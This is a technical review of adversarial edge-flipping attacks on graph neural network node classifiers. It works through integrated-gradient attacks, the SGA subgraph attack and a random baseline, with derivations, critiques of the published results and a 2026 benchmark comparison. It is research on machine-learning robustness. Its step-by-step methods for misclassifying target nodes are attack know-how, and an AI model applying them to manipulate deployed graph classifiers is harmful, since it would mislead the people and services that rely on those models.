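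IG-FGSM is designed to increase the loss, so it uses the same sign rule as FGA. IG-JSMA does the opposite because it is designed to lower a probability, so it adds edges with large negative scores and deletes edges with large positive ones.

For a correctly classified target they are close relatives. If $p$ is the probability of the true class, the loss is $-\ln p$, and

$$\frac{\partial L_t}{\partial A_{ij}} = -\frac{1}{p} \, \frac{\partial p}{\partial A_{ij}}$$

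For any one graph, the factor $1/p$ is the same for all edges, so without integration the two rules rank the edges identically. Along a path, $p$ changes, and the loss gives extra weight to points where the model gives the true class a low probability, so the rankings can differ. The two methods probably perform similarly, but Wu and colleagues report results only for IG-JSMA, which don't directly measure the performance of IG-FGSM.

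### Integrating along one edge

The averaging model shows what integration can repair. The target and its two neighbours have scores that add up to −2.5, and the attacker considers linking the target to a node with a score of +2. With the new edge at strength $a$, the average and its slope are

$$f(a) = \frac{-2.5 + 2a}{3 + a}, \qquad f'(a) = \frac{8.5}{(3 + a)^2}$$

FGA uses the slope at $a = 0$, which is 0.944. The integral of the slope from 0 to 1 is $8.5 \left( \frac{1}{3} - \frac{1}{4} \right) = 0.708$, which equals the true effect of the flip.

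The $m$-step average is close but not exact. With two steps, it averages the slopes at $a = 0.5$ and $a = 1$, which are 0.694 and 0.531, to get 0.613. This is too low because the slope falls as $a$ increases, and each step samples the end of its interval, where the slope is smallest. Twenty steps give 0.698. Sampling the middle of each interval would be more accurate, since two midpoints already give 0.705.

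Integration also removes FGA's bias towards additions in this model. After the first flip, FGA wrongly scored adding the +1 node above deleting the −1 neighbour. Integrating along each edge separately gives 0.225 for the addition and 0.292 for the deletion, which ranks them correctly. An attacker would benefit only by recomputing the scores after the first flip, which the published algorithm doesn't do.

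Integrating along each edge separately takes $m$ backward passes per edge. A direct attack on Cora has 2,707 pairs to consider, so using 20 steps for each would take 54,140 backward passes. The attacker could instead measure the exact effect of every flip with one forward pass each, or 2,707 in total. Integrated gradients only save work when a single path serves all the edges together, which is how Wu and colleagues use them.

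### Integrating along all edges together

On a shared path, an edge's score reflects its influence while all the other entries are also changing. The attacker wants to know the effect of flipping only that edge.

A product of two edges illustrates the difference. Suppose a node two steps from the target contributes $a \cdot b \cdot s$ to the target's score, where $a$ and $b$ are the strengths of the two edges that connect them. Both edges are present, so $a = b = 1$, and deleting either one removes the whole contribution $s$. On the path from the empty graph to the current one, both strengths equal $\alpha$, so the slope with respect to $a$ is $\alpha s$, which averages to $s/2$. The same holds for $b$, so each edge scores $s/2$. The two scores add up to the effect of removing both edges, as completeness requires, but each is half the effect of deleting that edge alone. The plain gradient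 at the current graph equals that effect, $s$, for each edge.

For two absent edges, the error is in the opposite direction. Adding only one of them has no effect, but the path to the complete graph gives each a score of $s/2$.

The averaging model has the same problem. The last column of this table moves the two existing edges together for deletions and the two candidate edges together for additions:

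| Flip | True effect | Plain gradient | Path along that edge alone | Path along all edges of its kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the +2 node | +0.708 | +0.944 | +0.708 | +0.594 |
| Add the +1 node | +0.458 | +0.611 | +0.458 | +0.339 |
| Delete the −1 neighbour | +0.083 | +0.056 | +0.083 | +0.054 |
| Delete the −0.5 neighbour | −0.167 | −0.111 | −0.167 | −0.221 |

The shared path is no more accurate than the plain gradient on the one useful deletion. It underestimates the additions, which the plain gradient overestimates, but the ranking happens to stay the same.

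However, this example favours the method because it has only two candidates. On Cora, a target with two neighbours has 2,705 absent edges, and the path to the complete graph raises them all at once. Almost from the start, the target averages over so many nodes that no single added one matters much. If the scores of those 2,705 nodes average zero, the score for adding the +2 node drops to about 0.005. Deleting the −1 neighbour still scores 0.054, since the deletion path involves only existing edges. A merged ranking would therefore put the deletion far ahead of the addition, although the addition has more than eight times the effect. The additions are still ranked correctly among themselves in this model, because the averaging dilutes every candidate in the same way.

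That prediction seems to conflict with Wu and colleagues' observation that the attacks they studied tend to favour adding edges. Either a trained GCN behaves quite differently from the averaging model along this path, or their code differs from the description in the text.

They also present integrated gradients as an approximation to Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players by their average contribution. This is a sensible way to assign credit for a prediction, but an attacker limited to three flips needs to know the effect of one flip on the graph in its present state, not an average over many states.

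### The printed formula and public code

The formula in Wu and colleagues' preprint doesn't settle what they computed. (The conference version appeared under a slightly different title, *Adversarial Examples for Graph Data* (2019).) For additions, the preprint evaluates the gradient of

$$F\left( \frac{k}{m} \times (1 - A_{ij}) \right)$$

If the formula is applied to the whole matrix at once, this path starts from the empty graph and ends at the complement of the current one, where every absent edge is present and every existing edge is gone. It never passes through the current graph. In the averaging model, it gives the +2 node a score of 1.108 against a true effect of 0.708, because the target's real neighbours are missing throughout. If the formula is applied to one entry at a time, with all other edges left alone, it describes the path along a single edge, which is exact but slow to compute.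 Neither reading matches the accompanying text, in which the path for additions runs between the all-one matrix and the current graph.

Some of these details can be checked in public code. StellarGraph is a graph-learning library from CSIRO's Data61, where five of the paper's six authors worked. Its code for graph attention networks, which learn how much weight to give each neighbour, differentiates a class score, as in IG-JSMA. It sets one path position for all layers of the model, so the edges move along the path together. A separate switch selects absent edges, and according to the code comments, the scores for existing edges are unreliable when it is on. With the switch off and an all-zero baseline, only the scores for existing edges are accurate. The library thus scores additions and deletions separately, and the comments don't indicate that the two sets of scores share a scale.

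Two graph-attack toolkits include IG-FGSM. The documentation for GraphWar, now called GreatX, describes its `IGAttack` as an implementation of the method. By default, it uses 20 steps, flips only edges that touch the target, leaves features unchanged and sets the budget to the target's degree. The documentation doesn't specify the integration path. DeepRobust's *Introduction to Graph Attack with Examples* also lists an `IGAttack` among its targeted attacks. Anyone who publishes IG-FGSM results from either toolkit should report which path the code follows, since the path can change the edge ranking.

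### The comparison with removing edges one by one

Wu and colleagues checked their scores against brute force. For one target, with the GCN's weights fixed, they removed each nearby edge in turn and recorded how much the probability of the winning class changed. They plotted these changes next to the plain gradients and the integrated gradients at 20 steps. Removing most edges hardly changed the probability. The plain gradients gave nearly all of these edges some importance, whereas the integrated gradients looked much like the brute-force values.

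This comparison is encouraging but limited. It is a drawing of one node's neighbourhood, with no correlation or error value. More importantly, it tests only the removal of existing edges, while the attack mostly adds edges. It therefore does not test the all-one baseline, where the argument for the method is weakest.

StellarGraph's later demonstration, *Interpreting nodes and edges with saliency maps in GCN*, has the same gap. It trains a GCN on Cora and scores the edges around one paper, using 50 steps from the all-zero baseline. Of the more than 7 million entries in the score matrix, 210 are non-zero, which matches the number of links within two steps of the target, counting self-loops and some links in both directions. Absent edges score zero, as the formula implies. The demonstration then removes the edges one at a time and compares the results with the scores only by eye, describing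 them as "relatively consistent". It appears to normalise the matrix before removing edges, so the weights of the remaining edges do not adjust. This makes the test easier by leaving out the change in degrees that causes much of the error in the averaging model.

### Undefended attack results

The attack experiments used the two citation graphs and Polblogs, with 10% of the nodes for training and 10% for validation. Wu and colleagues retrained the GCN after each attack, so the experiments test poisoning. They call one of the graphs Cora-ML, but the size they list matches ordinary Cora.

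The most direct evidence for integration compares JSMA with and without it on 100 random targets per graph. These are the numbers of targets that the GCN still classified correctly:

| | Cora-ML | Citeseer | Polblogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA, plain gradients | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| IG-JSMA | 0 | 1 | 1 |

On any single graph, a gap of three to five nodes could be chance. But the integrated version did better on all three graphs, and in total 14 of 300 targets survived plain JSMA, while only 2 of 300 survived the integrated version. If the attacks were equally good and the survivors independent, a split that uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. So integration probably helped, at least with these trained models. It had little room to help, because plain JSMA already succeeded on at least 94% of the targets. Wu and colleagues don't state the budget, and a smaller one would have separated the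 two attacks better.

A second test used 40 targets per graph: the 10 with the highest prediction scores, the 10 with the lowest and 20 at random. Before the attacks, their average classification margins were 0.693 on Cora-ML and 0.636 on Citeseer. Afterwards, without any defence, they were:

| | Cora-ML: margin | Still correct | Citeseer: margin | Still correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | −0.833 ± 0.210 | 1 of 40 | −0.777 ± 0.279 | 1 of 40 |
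| JSMA | −0.828 ± 0.225 | 0 of 40 | −0.806 ± 0.186 | 2 of 40 |
| Nettack | −0.839 ± 0.343 | 1 of 40 | −0.787 ± 0.332 | 1 of 40 |
| IG-JSMA | −0.897 ± 0.114 | 0 of 40 | −0.876 ± 0.186 | 1 of 40 |

The attacks' accuracy results differ by one or two nodes at most, which is too little to rank them. IG-JSMA has the lowest average margin on both graphs, by 0.06 to 0.10. If the ± values are standard deviations across the 40 targets, those leads are one to two standard errors, which is suggestive at best. The attacks share the same targets, so a node-by-node comparison might be more decisive, but the paper doesn't include one. Wu and colleagues also call IG-JSMA more stable because its margins vary less, which is true on Cora-ML, but plain JSMA has the same spread on Citeseer.

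The comparison may also have favoured IG-JSMA. Wu and colleagues limited the baselines to direct attacks, which they considered stronger, but do not mention the same limit for their own method. If IG-JSMA could also flip edges not attached to the target node, it had more edges to choose from.

There is little evidence on IG-FGSM itself. In the DeepRobust GitHub discussion *The problem of graph adversarial attacks*, one user reported that the toolkit's integrated-gradients example succeeded on less than 40% of targets on Citeseer, while Nettack exceeded 90%, and asked which parameters to adjust. The user was also having trouble installing the software, and the low success rate could be due to the settings or the implementation as easily as the method. It is still far below the near-total success that Wu and colleagues reported for IG-JSMA on the same dataset.

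## How SGA attacks through a linear surrogate and a small subgraph

FGA and IG-FGSM compute gradients over the whole adjacency matrix, although only the part of the graph near the target node can affect its prediction. Li and colleagues designed SGA to use only that part. They also replaced the GCN surrogate with an SGC, so the attack takes little compute and is simple enough to check by hand.

### The steps of the attack

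The attacker starts with a target $t$, its true class $y$ and a budget $\Delta$, and proceeds as follows:

1. Train a $k$-layer SGC on the labelled nodes and freeze its weights. Li and colleagues use $k = 2$.
2. Find $c'$, the class other than $y$ that the SGC considers most probable for the target. The attack aims for this class from start to finish.
3. Extract the $k$-hop subgraph, which contains all nodes within $k$ steps of the target and all edges between them.
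4. Take every node labelled $c'$ as a candidate for a new link. Compute the gradient for linking each one to the target, and keep the $\Delta$ candidates with the largest gradients.
5. Score the subgraph's edges and the possible links to candidates with the same rule as in FGA, $S_{ij} = g_{ij}(1 - 2A_{ij})$, and make the flip with the highest score.
6. If the flip added an edge, expand the subgraph around the new neighbour. Return to step 5 until the budget runs out.

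Here $g_{ij}$ is the gradient of the loss

$$\tilde{L}_t = \ln Z_{tc'} - \ln Z_{ty}$$

FGA's cross-entropy loss has only the second term.

An influence attack can add links between the candidates and the target's neighbours, but not links to the target. Li and colleagues still choose the candidates by the gradient of a link to the target.

Step 4 greatly shrinks the search. The experiments use Cora's largest connected component, which has 2,485 nodes, an average of about 355 per class. The budget equals the target's degree, which averages about four, so a typical attack keeps four candidates. However, the step uses the labels of all nodes, including those the victim has yet to classify. An attacker without these labels could use the surrogate's predictions instead, though this would presumably make the attack less effective.

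### Why the subgraph gives the full prediction

The entry $[\hat{A}^2]_{tj}$ adds up the products of edge weights along every two-step route from $t$ to $j$, where a self-loop counts as a step. Every edge on these routes has both ends within two steps of the target, so the subgraph contains every term in the sum.

SGA uses node degrees from the full graph because a node two steps from the target may have links that lead out of the subgraph. Counting only the links inside would make that node's degree too low and its weight too high. With the full-graph degrees, the subgraph reproduces the target's prediction exactly.

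SGA never considers deleting an edge that leads out of the subgraph, even though this would slightly change the prediction by lowering the nearer node's degree. This omission probably weakens the attack only a little.

SGA expands the subgraph after adding an edge to keep the prediction exact. When the attacker links the target to a node $u$, the neighbours of $u$ come within two steps of the target and start to contribute to the prediction, so SGA includes the edges that lead to them. Deletions need no adjustment, because a node that the target can no longer reach in two steps gets a weight of zero.

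### The logit gap as a weighted sum

The raw class scores before softmax are called logits. Softmax exponentiates them and divides each by the same sum, which cancels when one log-probability is subtracted from another. With $x_j$ for the features of node $j$ and $w_c$ for the column of $W$ that belongs to class $c$, SGA's loss becomes

$$\ln Z_{tc'} - \ln Z_{ty} = \sum_j [\hat{A}^2]_{tj} \, s_j, \qquad s_j = x_j (w_{c'} - w_y)$$

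The score $s_j$ depends only on the node's own features. On Cora it is a sum over the words in paper $j$, and it is positive when those words are stronger evidence for $c'$ than for $y$. The graph determines the weight of each score. When the weighted sum rises above zero, the SGC ranks $c'$ above the true class $y$.

Writing $\tilde{d}_i = d_i + 1$, the weights are

$$[\hat{A}^2]_{tj} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\tilde{d}_t \tilde{d}_j}} \sum_i \frac{1}{\tilde{d}_i}$$

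where $i$ runs over the nodes that $t$ and $j$ both have as neighbours, counting each node as its own neighbour.

Suppose the attacker links the target to a node $u$ with which it shares no neighbours. There are now two routes of length two from $t$ to $u$, one through the self-loop at $t$ and one through the self-loop at $u$. The weight of $u$ is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\tilde{d}_t \tilde{d}_u}} \left( \frac{1}{\tilde{d}_t} + \frac{1}{\tilde{d}_u} \right)$$

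with both degrees taken after the flip. It falls quickly as $u$ gains links. For a target that had two links before the flip, the weight is 0.168 if $u$ had one link, 0.101 if it had three and 0.048 if it had ten. A node with few links and strong wrong-class features is therefore an effective addition, because $s_u$ is large and counts for more than the same score would at a well-connected node.

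A well-connected node also contributes through its neighbours. If each of those has four links, the neighbours of the ten-link node have a combined weight of 0.186, compared with 0.075 for the single neighbour of the one-link node. The total weight of the new node and its neighbours is about the same in both cases, 0.23 and 0.24. But the attacker can pick a one-link node for its own unusually high score, while most of a ten-link node's contribution is an average over its neighbours.

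The formula also helps explain why influence attacks are weaker. If the attacker links $u$ to the target's neighbour $i$, only one two-step route leads from $t$ to $u$, and its weight is $1/(\tilde{d}_i \sqrt{\tilde{d}_t \tilde{d}_u})$. If the target has two links before the attack, and the neighbour and candidate have one each, this weight is 0.111, compared with 0.168 for a direct link. The candidate's neighbours are three steps from the target, so they contribute nothing.

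### What the edge scores leave out

The gap is still not linear in the edges, so SGA, like FGA, has to extrapolate from a gradient. SGA's gradient omits two things that matter.

The candidate's neighbours are missing because they enter the subgraph only after the attacker has linked the candidate to the target. The degrees also stay constant during differentiation. The code of GreatX, which includes a PyTorch version of SGA, updates them only after each flip. For a candidate outside the subgraph, SGA's score is therefore $s_u$ times the weight above, but with the degrees from before the flip.

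A small example shows how much this can matter. As in the averaging example for FGA, the target's score is −1 and its two neighbours' scores are −1 and −0.5. The neighbours have no other links. All the candidates' existing neighbours have a score of +1 and four links each. The gap starts at −0.955:

| Flip | SGA's score | True change in the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Add a +2 node with one link | 0.680 | +0.572 |
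| Add a +1.5 node with one link | 0.510 | +0.488 |
| Add a +2 node with ten links | 0.148 | +0.506 |
| Delete the −1 neighbour | 0.674 | +0.205 |
| Delete the −0.5 neighbour | 0.503 | −0.045 |

SGA badly underestimates the effect of the ten-link node. The true effect is 0.506, of which the node's own features contribute only 0.096 and its neighbours 0.186. The remaining 0.224 is dilution, because the target now has more links and the evidence for its true class counts for less. SGA's score omits both the neighbours' contribution and the dilution.

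SGA's score has the opposite error for deletions, overestimating their benefit because it treats degrees as constant. Removing a neighbour removes some evidence for the true class, but it also lowers the target's degree, which gives the remaining evidence more weight. The score omits this second effect, so in the last row an attacker who followed it would make a flip that hurts the attack. In the averaging model, the error in FGA's gradients favoured additions instead.

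SGA still makes the best choice here, but only narrowly. Without the first candidate, it would delete the −1 neighbour, even though either of the remaining additions would have more than twice the effect of that deletion. Errors should be smaller for targets with more links, because one flip changes their degree by a smaller fraction.

GreatX also differs from the published algorithm. It doesn't expand the subgraph after adding an edge, which probably matters little because, in a linear model with constant degrees, the scores of most other flips don't depend on the new node's neighbours. In a direct attack, it can delete any edge in the subgraph, including edges that don't touch the target, which is worth checking for when using the code to study direct attacks. In an influence attack, it keeps three candidates instead of $\Delta$.

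### Limiting the candidates to one class

SGA selects candidates by label, but the gap depends on their features. SGA therefore excludes a paper with a label other than $c'$, even if its words point strongly to $c'$ or strongly away from $y$ and so give it a higher $s_j$ than any node labelled $c'$.

Fixing the class at the start can also make SGA use more flips than necessary. Suppose the target's gap is −1.0 for the second most probable class and −1.1 for the third. If each node from the second class raises its gap by 0.3 and each node from the third raises its gap by 0.5, the attacker needs four flips to reach the second class but only three to reach the third. SGA still chooses the second class because it is closer on the clean graph. Nettack doesn't have this restriction, since it looks for the best wrong class again with every flip it evaluates.

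Both losses depend on the data. In a homophilous graph whose classes have distinctive vocabularies, the highest-scoring nodes probably carry the label $c'$, and SGA has hundreds of them to choose from, so it should usually find good ones. The restriction looks riskier where labels and features match poorly.

### The scale factor does not change the ranking

Li and colleagues divide the logits by a scale factor $\epsilon = 5$ before applying softmax. Neural networks tend to be overconfident, and the SGC surrogate often gives the predicted class a probability near 1 and the next class a probability near 0. Li and colleagues argue that this makes the gradients vanish and weakens the attack. They show in plots that scaling moves the probabilities away from 0 and 1, but don't compare the attack's success with and without scaling.

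For the loss that SGA actually uses, the problem doesn't arise. This is a derivation from their formulas, not a result that they report. Let $z_{tc}$ be the target's logit for class $c$. With the scale factor, the two terms are

$$\ln Z_{tc'} = \frac{z_{tc'}}{\epsilon} - \ln \sum_c e^{z_{tc}/\epsilon}, \qquad \ln Z_{ty} = \frac{z_{ty}}{\epsilon} - \ln \sum_c e^{z_{tc}/\epsilon}$$

Subtracting one from the other removes the sum:

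$$\tilde{L}_t = \frac{z_{tc'} - z_{ty}}{\epsilon}$$

Every edge's gradient is therefore exactly $1/\epsilon$ times what it would be without scaling. SGA only compares scores with each other, so it makes the same flips whether $\epsilon$ is 1, 5 or 100. The choice of $c'$ doesn't change either, because dividing all the logits by 5 preserves their order.

Scaling does matter for cross-entropy. Take two classes with logits of 10 for the true class and 0 for the wrong one. The derivatives with respect to the wrong-class logit are:

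| Loss | No scaling | Logits divided by 5 |
|---|---|---|
| SGA's loss | 1 | 0.2 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.00005 | 0.024 |

The scale factor makes the cross-entropy gradient about 500 times larger and SGA's gradient five times smaller. Even with cross-entropy, scaling can't change the ranking of edges when there are two classes, because the same small factor multiplies every edge's gradient. With more classes it can, because the loss weights each wrong class by its probability and scaling evens out those probabilities. Scaling also helps with rounding, since a 32-bit program rounds the true class's probability to exactly 1 once its score leads by more than about 17, and part of the gradient disappears.

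The authors' code matches the derivation. The README of the official SGA repository, reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, lists GraphWar as one of the PyTorch implementations, and the same GitHub account hosts both projects. GreatX's *Source code for graphwar.attack.targeted.sg_attack* divides the logits by `eps`, set to 5 by default, takes the log-softmax and subtracts one class's log-probability from another's. The newer version does the same calculation but calls the factor `tau`. Both versions choose the wrong class once, before the first flip. FGA in GreatX instead applies cross-entropy to the scaled logits, so the factor can have an effect. Nettack in GreatX compares raw logits without a scale factor.

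An implementation could still benefit from scaling if it computed the probabilities and clipped them away from zero before taking logarithms. A wrong class whose probability fell below the clipping threshold would then have no gradient. GreatX avoids this by using log-softmax.

### Time and memory

Li and colleagues compare the computational complexity of SGA with that of Nettack and GradArgmax. In their estimates, $d$ is the average degree, $|E|$ is the number of edges, and $r$ is the number of nodes whose edges the attacker may flip. In a direct attack $r = 1$, and in an influence attack $r$ is the number of the target's neighbours.

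| | Memory | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Nettack | $\lvert E \rvert$ | $\Delta \, r N d^2$ |
| GradArgmax, deletions only | $\lvert E \rvert$ | $\Delta + \lvert E \rvert d^2$ |
| GradArgmax, additions too | $N^2$ | $\Delta + N^2 d^2$ |
| SGA | $d^k + \Delta r$ | $\Delta (d^k + \Delta r) \, d^k$ |

The expressions for SGA slightly understate its computation because they omit $N$. To choose its candidates, SGA first computes a gradient for every node labelled $c'$, and the number of these nodes grows with $N$. On Pubmed, which has three classes, there are about 6,600 of them on average. SGA makes this pass once per target.

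The measured differences are very large. Li and colleagues used the form of GradArgmax that scores additions too, and ran the attacks on 1,000 random targets per graph. Each cell gives the average time per target in a direct attack and the memory needed to store the graph or subgraph:

| | Citeseer | Cora | Pubmed | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradArgmax | 0.188 s, 17 MB | 0.297 s, 23 MB | 13.9 s, 1,483 MB | out of memory |
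| Nettack | 0.722 s, 66 KB | 1.151 s, 66 KB | 39.5 s, 769 KB | no time, 180 MB |
| SGA | 0.006 s, 2 KB | 0.011 s, 2 KB | 0.020 s, 4 KB | 12.2 s, 14 MB |

On Pubmed, SGA was about 2,000 times as fast as Nettack in the direct attack. In the influence attack, it took 0.021 seconds against Nettack's 120.8, a factor of more than 5,700. These times exclude training the surrogate, but an attacker trains it once and can reuse it for every target. Nettack also spends time checking the degree distribution, a test that SGA skips. (Li and colleagues measure the disturbance afterwards instead, with a quantity that they call degree assortativity change.)

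Li and colleagues' formulas predict that SGA should be 134 times as fast as Nettack in a direct attack on Citeseer, close to the 120 times they measured. For Pubmed, the same calculation gives about 800 times, well short of the measured 2,000. The formulas are a useful rough guide, but the software and the constant factors that they omit evidently affect speed too.

Reddit is a graph of forum posts with 232,965 nodes and 11.7 million edges. A dense matrix for it would take about 217 GB, far more than the memory of the graphics card used in the experiments, so GradArgmax could not run. Nettack could store the graph in 180 MB, so the problem was probably its running time. If that time scaled from Pubmed to Reddit as the formula predicts, attacking a single target would take about two months.

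SGA's subgraph isn't always tiny, however. The average node on Reddit has about 100 links, so $d^2$ is about 10,000. But if Nettack and SGA stored edges in the same format, SGA's 14 MB would hold roughly 900,000 edges, or about 8% of the graph. The $d^2$ formula assumes that every node has the average degree and ignores the many links among the target's neighbours.

### Accuracy when the victim is also an SGC

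The simplest test of the chosen flips uses a victim with the same architecture as the surrogate. Li and colleagues ran this as a poisoning test, retraining an SGC on each changed graph. The retrained weights should be close to the surrogate's, because an SGC has no hidden layer and training it amounts to logistic regression on averaged features. For the same reason, an SGC surrogate largely avoids a problem Liu and colleagues found with GCNs, whose gradients varied with their random starting weights.

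The table gives the percentage of targets that the SGC still classified correctly. DICE is the class-based random baseline that Chen and colleagues also used.

| | Citeseer | Cora | Pubmed | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 71.8 | 83.1 | 84.2 | 93.8 |
| **Direct attack** | | | | |
| Random flips | 62.0 | 67.5 | 76.6 | 88.6 |
| DICE | 55.0 | 58.4 | 65.0 | 84.2 |
| GradArgmax | 12.2 | 25.2 | 14.8 | – |
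| Nettack | 3.7 | 1.0 | 2.0 | – |
| SGA | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| **Influence attack** | | | | |
| DICE | 69.4 | 80.5 | 83.6 | 93.7 |
| GradArgmax | 47.8 | 65.1 | 73.2 | – |
| Nettack | 31.4 | 48.4 | 61.4 | – |
| SGA | 33.1 | 46.2 | 63.4 | 78.9 |

SGA and Nettack are about equally effective. In the direct attack on Cora they differ by 5 targets out of 1,000, which could easily be chance. On Citeseer, 18 targets survived SGA and 37 survived Nettack, a more convincing lead for SGA. Li and colleagues write that SGA gives the best results in all cases on the two larger graphs, but Nettack did better in the influence attack on Pubmed.

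This is a good result for SGA, because Nettack used the same surrogate weights and evaluated each flip's full effect. The errors in SGA's scores and its restriction to one class therefore reduced its performance little at this budget. But a budget equal to the target's degree is fairly large, and allowing only one or two flips would be a harder test of the ranking.

The budget matters even more on Reddit, where an average target gets about 100 flips, so reducing accuracy to 1.2% took far more changes than on Cora. Random flips with the same budget only reduced accuracy to 88.6%, so SGA's choice of flips clearly made a difference. With the influence attack, the SGC still classified 78.9% of the Reddit targets correctly. Li and colleagues also tried the flips on other architectures, including a GCN, which classified 5.4% of the Reddit targets correctly after the direct attack.

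GradArgmax did much worse than SGA, and Li and colleagues give three possible reasons. SGA's loss takes the second most probable class into account, its scale factor prevents vanishing gradients, and its flips stay close to the target. The derivation above shows that the scale factor gives no advantage with SGA's own loss, but GradArgmax uses cross-entropy and may well have had vanishing gradients. It seems at least as likely that GradArgmax did worse because, according to their cost analysis, it computes its gradients only once, whereas SGA recomputes them after each flip. Running GradArgmax with scaled logits, and then with recomputed gradients, would separate these explanations.

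### The choice of k

Li and colleagues also varied $k$ from 1 to 4 on Citeseer and Cora. The attack on SGC and GCN victims worked best at $k = 2$, while other architectures were more vulnerable at $k = 1$ or $k = 3$. Changing $k$ changes both the radius of the subgraph and the number of layers in the surrogate. The number of layers is the more likely cause of these differences, because the subgraph reproduces the surrogate's prediction at every $k$. Two-layer models usually classify these graphs best, and a two-layer surrogate weights each node roughly as a two-layer victim does.

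At $k = 1$, the surrogate doesn't use nodes two steps away, so it can't guide an influence attack. Larger values quickly require much more computation. On Cora, $d^k$ grows from about 17 at $k = 2$ to 68 at $k = 3$ and 277 at $k = 4$. On Reddit, $d^3$ is about 990,000, over four times the number of nodes, so a three-hop subgraph would probably include most of the graph and SGA would lose much of its advantage.

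## How attack success is measured across datasets

On Cora, the original papers all report near-total success. Direct FGA changed the label of every target, IG-JSMA left none of 100 targets correctly classified, and SGA reduced an SGC's accuracy to 1.5%. These figures don't show which attack is strongest, because the papers use different flip limits, target nodes and measures of success.

### Different budgets, targets and metrics

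The table sets the three original protocols next to the one that Ngo and colleagues used in May 2026:

| | FGA (2018) | IG-JSMA (2019) | SGA (2020) | Benchmark (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets | Polblogs, Cora, Citeseer | Cora-ML, Citeseer, Polblogs | Citeseer, Cora, Pubmed, Reddit | Cora, Citeseer, Pubmed, Squirrel, Chameleon, OGB-arXiv |
| Budget | Up to 20 flips | Not stated | The target's degree | 1 to 5 flips |
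| Targets | 20 random nodes per class | 40 nodes by prediction score; 100 random nodes in one test | 1,000 random test nodes | 50 nodes per run, by degree, margin and chance |
| Victim retrained? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Tested both ways |
| Metric | Success rate, average number of modified links | Margin, share still correct | Share still correct, margin | Misclassification rate |

The choice of metric alone can change how successful an attack looks. SGC's misclassification rate on Cora was 98.5% after Li and colleagues' direct attack, but it was 16.9% before the attack.

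The budgets differ most for well-connected targets. The next table compares what each paper would allow with the number of flips needed in the averaging model from the FGA example:

| Target's links | Flips needed | FGA's limit | SGA's limit | Nettack's limit | Benchmark's largest budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| 20 | 9 | 20 | 20 | 22 | 5 |
| 60 | 26 | 20 | 60 | 62 | 5 |

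The same attack would therefore succeed on all three targets under the limits for SGA and Nettack, on two under FGA's limit, and on only one under a limit of five flips. A budget that grows with the target's degree also hides how much harder well-connected nodes are to attack, because it allows more flips on the nodes that require more.

Measured success also depends on which nodes are targeted. Wu and colleagues chose their 40 targets much as Zügner and colleagues did for Nettack. Ngo and colleagues describe this scheme as a de facto standard. A quarter of the targets are nodes that the victim model classifies correctly by only a small margin, so they are easy to attack. Few of the targets are likely to have many links, because few nodes in a citation graph do.

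Some details are missing. Chen and colleagues report that direct FGA succeeded on 85.7% of the Polblogs targets, but 85.7% of 40 targets is 34.3, which is not a whole number, so the figure may be an average over several runs. Ngo and colleagues could not tell whether Chen and colleagues had used more than one random split of the data or tuned the victim models, and they note that the evaluation code is not public. Li and colleagues tuned their victim models on the clean graph, but it is unclear whether they repeated this for different splits.

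### The design of the 2026 benchmark

Ngo and colleagues ran every attack under the same protocol on six graphs. Three are the citation graphs Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed, which are homophilous, meaning that most edges join nodes of the same class. Squirrel and Chameleon, whose edges are links between Wikipedia pages, are heterophilous, meaning that most edges join nodes of different classes. The sixth graph, OGB-arXiv, is a citation network of 169,343 computer science papers.

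Each graph except OGB-arXiv has five random splits, with 10% of the nodes for training, 10% for validation and 80% for testing. The GCN used on each split is the one of 2,187 configurations that did best on the validation nodes of the clean graph. The configurations vary in the number of layers, the size of the hidden vectors, the learning rate and other settings. The surrogates were tuned in the same way, with 243 configurations each.

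They then did three runs per split. In each run, they trained the victim on the clean graph and selected 50 test nodes that it classified correctly: the 10 with the highest degree, the 10 with the lowest, the 10 with the highest margin, the 10 with the lowest, and 10 at random. They attacked each target separately, starting from the clean graph each time. The victim's prediction on the changed graph gave the evasion result. They then retrained the victim on the changed graph, with the same settings, to get the poisoning result. With five splits, three runs and 50 targets, each reported rate covers 750 attacks.

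The pseudocode for this procedure contains an error. A target scores 1 if the victim still classifies it correctly, and the average score is used as the success rate, so a high rate would mean a weak attack. The reported rates rise as the attacker gets more flips, so they must count wrong predictions. The pseudocode for tuning also passes the test nodes to the training function, although the text says that tuning used only the training and validation nodes. This is probably also a slip, but worth checking in the public code, because tuning on test nodes would bias the results.

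The dataset table has a similar problem. For Cora, it lists the full graph's 2,708 nodes but only 5,069 edges, the number Li and colleagues give for the largest connected component. The Citeseer entry mixes the two in the same way. The benchmark may therefore have used the largest connected components, which leave out isolated papers and small clusters.

(The figure of 453,461 experiments is also slightly too high. About 78% of them are tuning runs, and the tuning total includes 14,151 from a column that only lists how many configurations each model has.)

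The benchmark covers six published attacks: FGA, SGA, Nettack, PR-BCD, PGD and GOttack. PGD (projected gradient descent) optimises fractional edges and then samples whole ones. GOttack scores edges much as Nettack does but considers only candidates with certain positions in the graph. The benchmark does not include IG-FGSM or IG-JSMA. SGA uses an SGC surrogate and the other five use a GCN. Ngo and colleagues tuned the surrogates for accuracy, so SGA's could end up with two, three or four layers, although Li and colleagues found that two layers worked best against a GCN.

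### L1D-RND, a baseline without gradients

The seventh attack is a baseline that Ngo and colleagues devised. L1D-RND uses no gradients, labels or surrogate. For each flip, it decides at random whether to add or delete an edge:

1. To add an edge, it draws a random sample of nodes that are not linked to the target, and links the target to the one with the highest degree.
2. To delete an edge, it draws a random sample of the target's original neighbours. For each one, it adds up the absolute feature values of that neighbour and the nodes around it, and it removes the edge to the neighbour with the largest total.

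On a citation graph, the total in the second step is roughly a count of words. Sampling first keeps the attack from always choosing the best-connected node in the whole graph.

Adding an edge in this way has a fair chance of helping the attack, because a random node in Cora usually belongs to one of the six wrong classes. A well-connected node also brings in the features of its many neighbours. Deleting an edge should help less, since few individual neighbours matter much. Ngo and colleagues tested add-only and delete-only versions, and the add-only version was the strongest in many settings, sometimes beating the full attack. L1D-RND beat purely random flips in 84% of the settings, by about five points on average.

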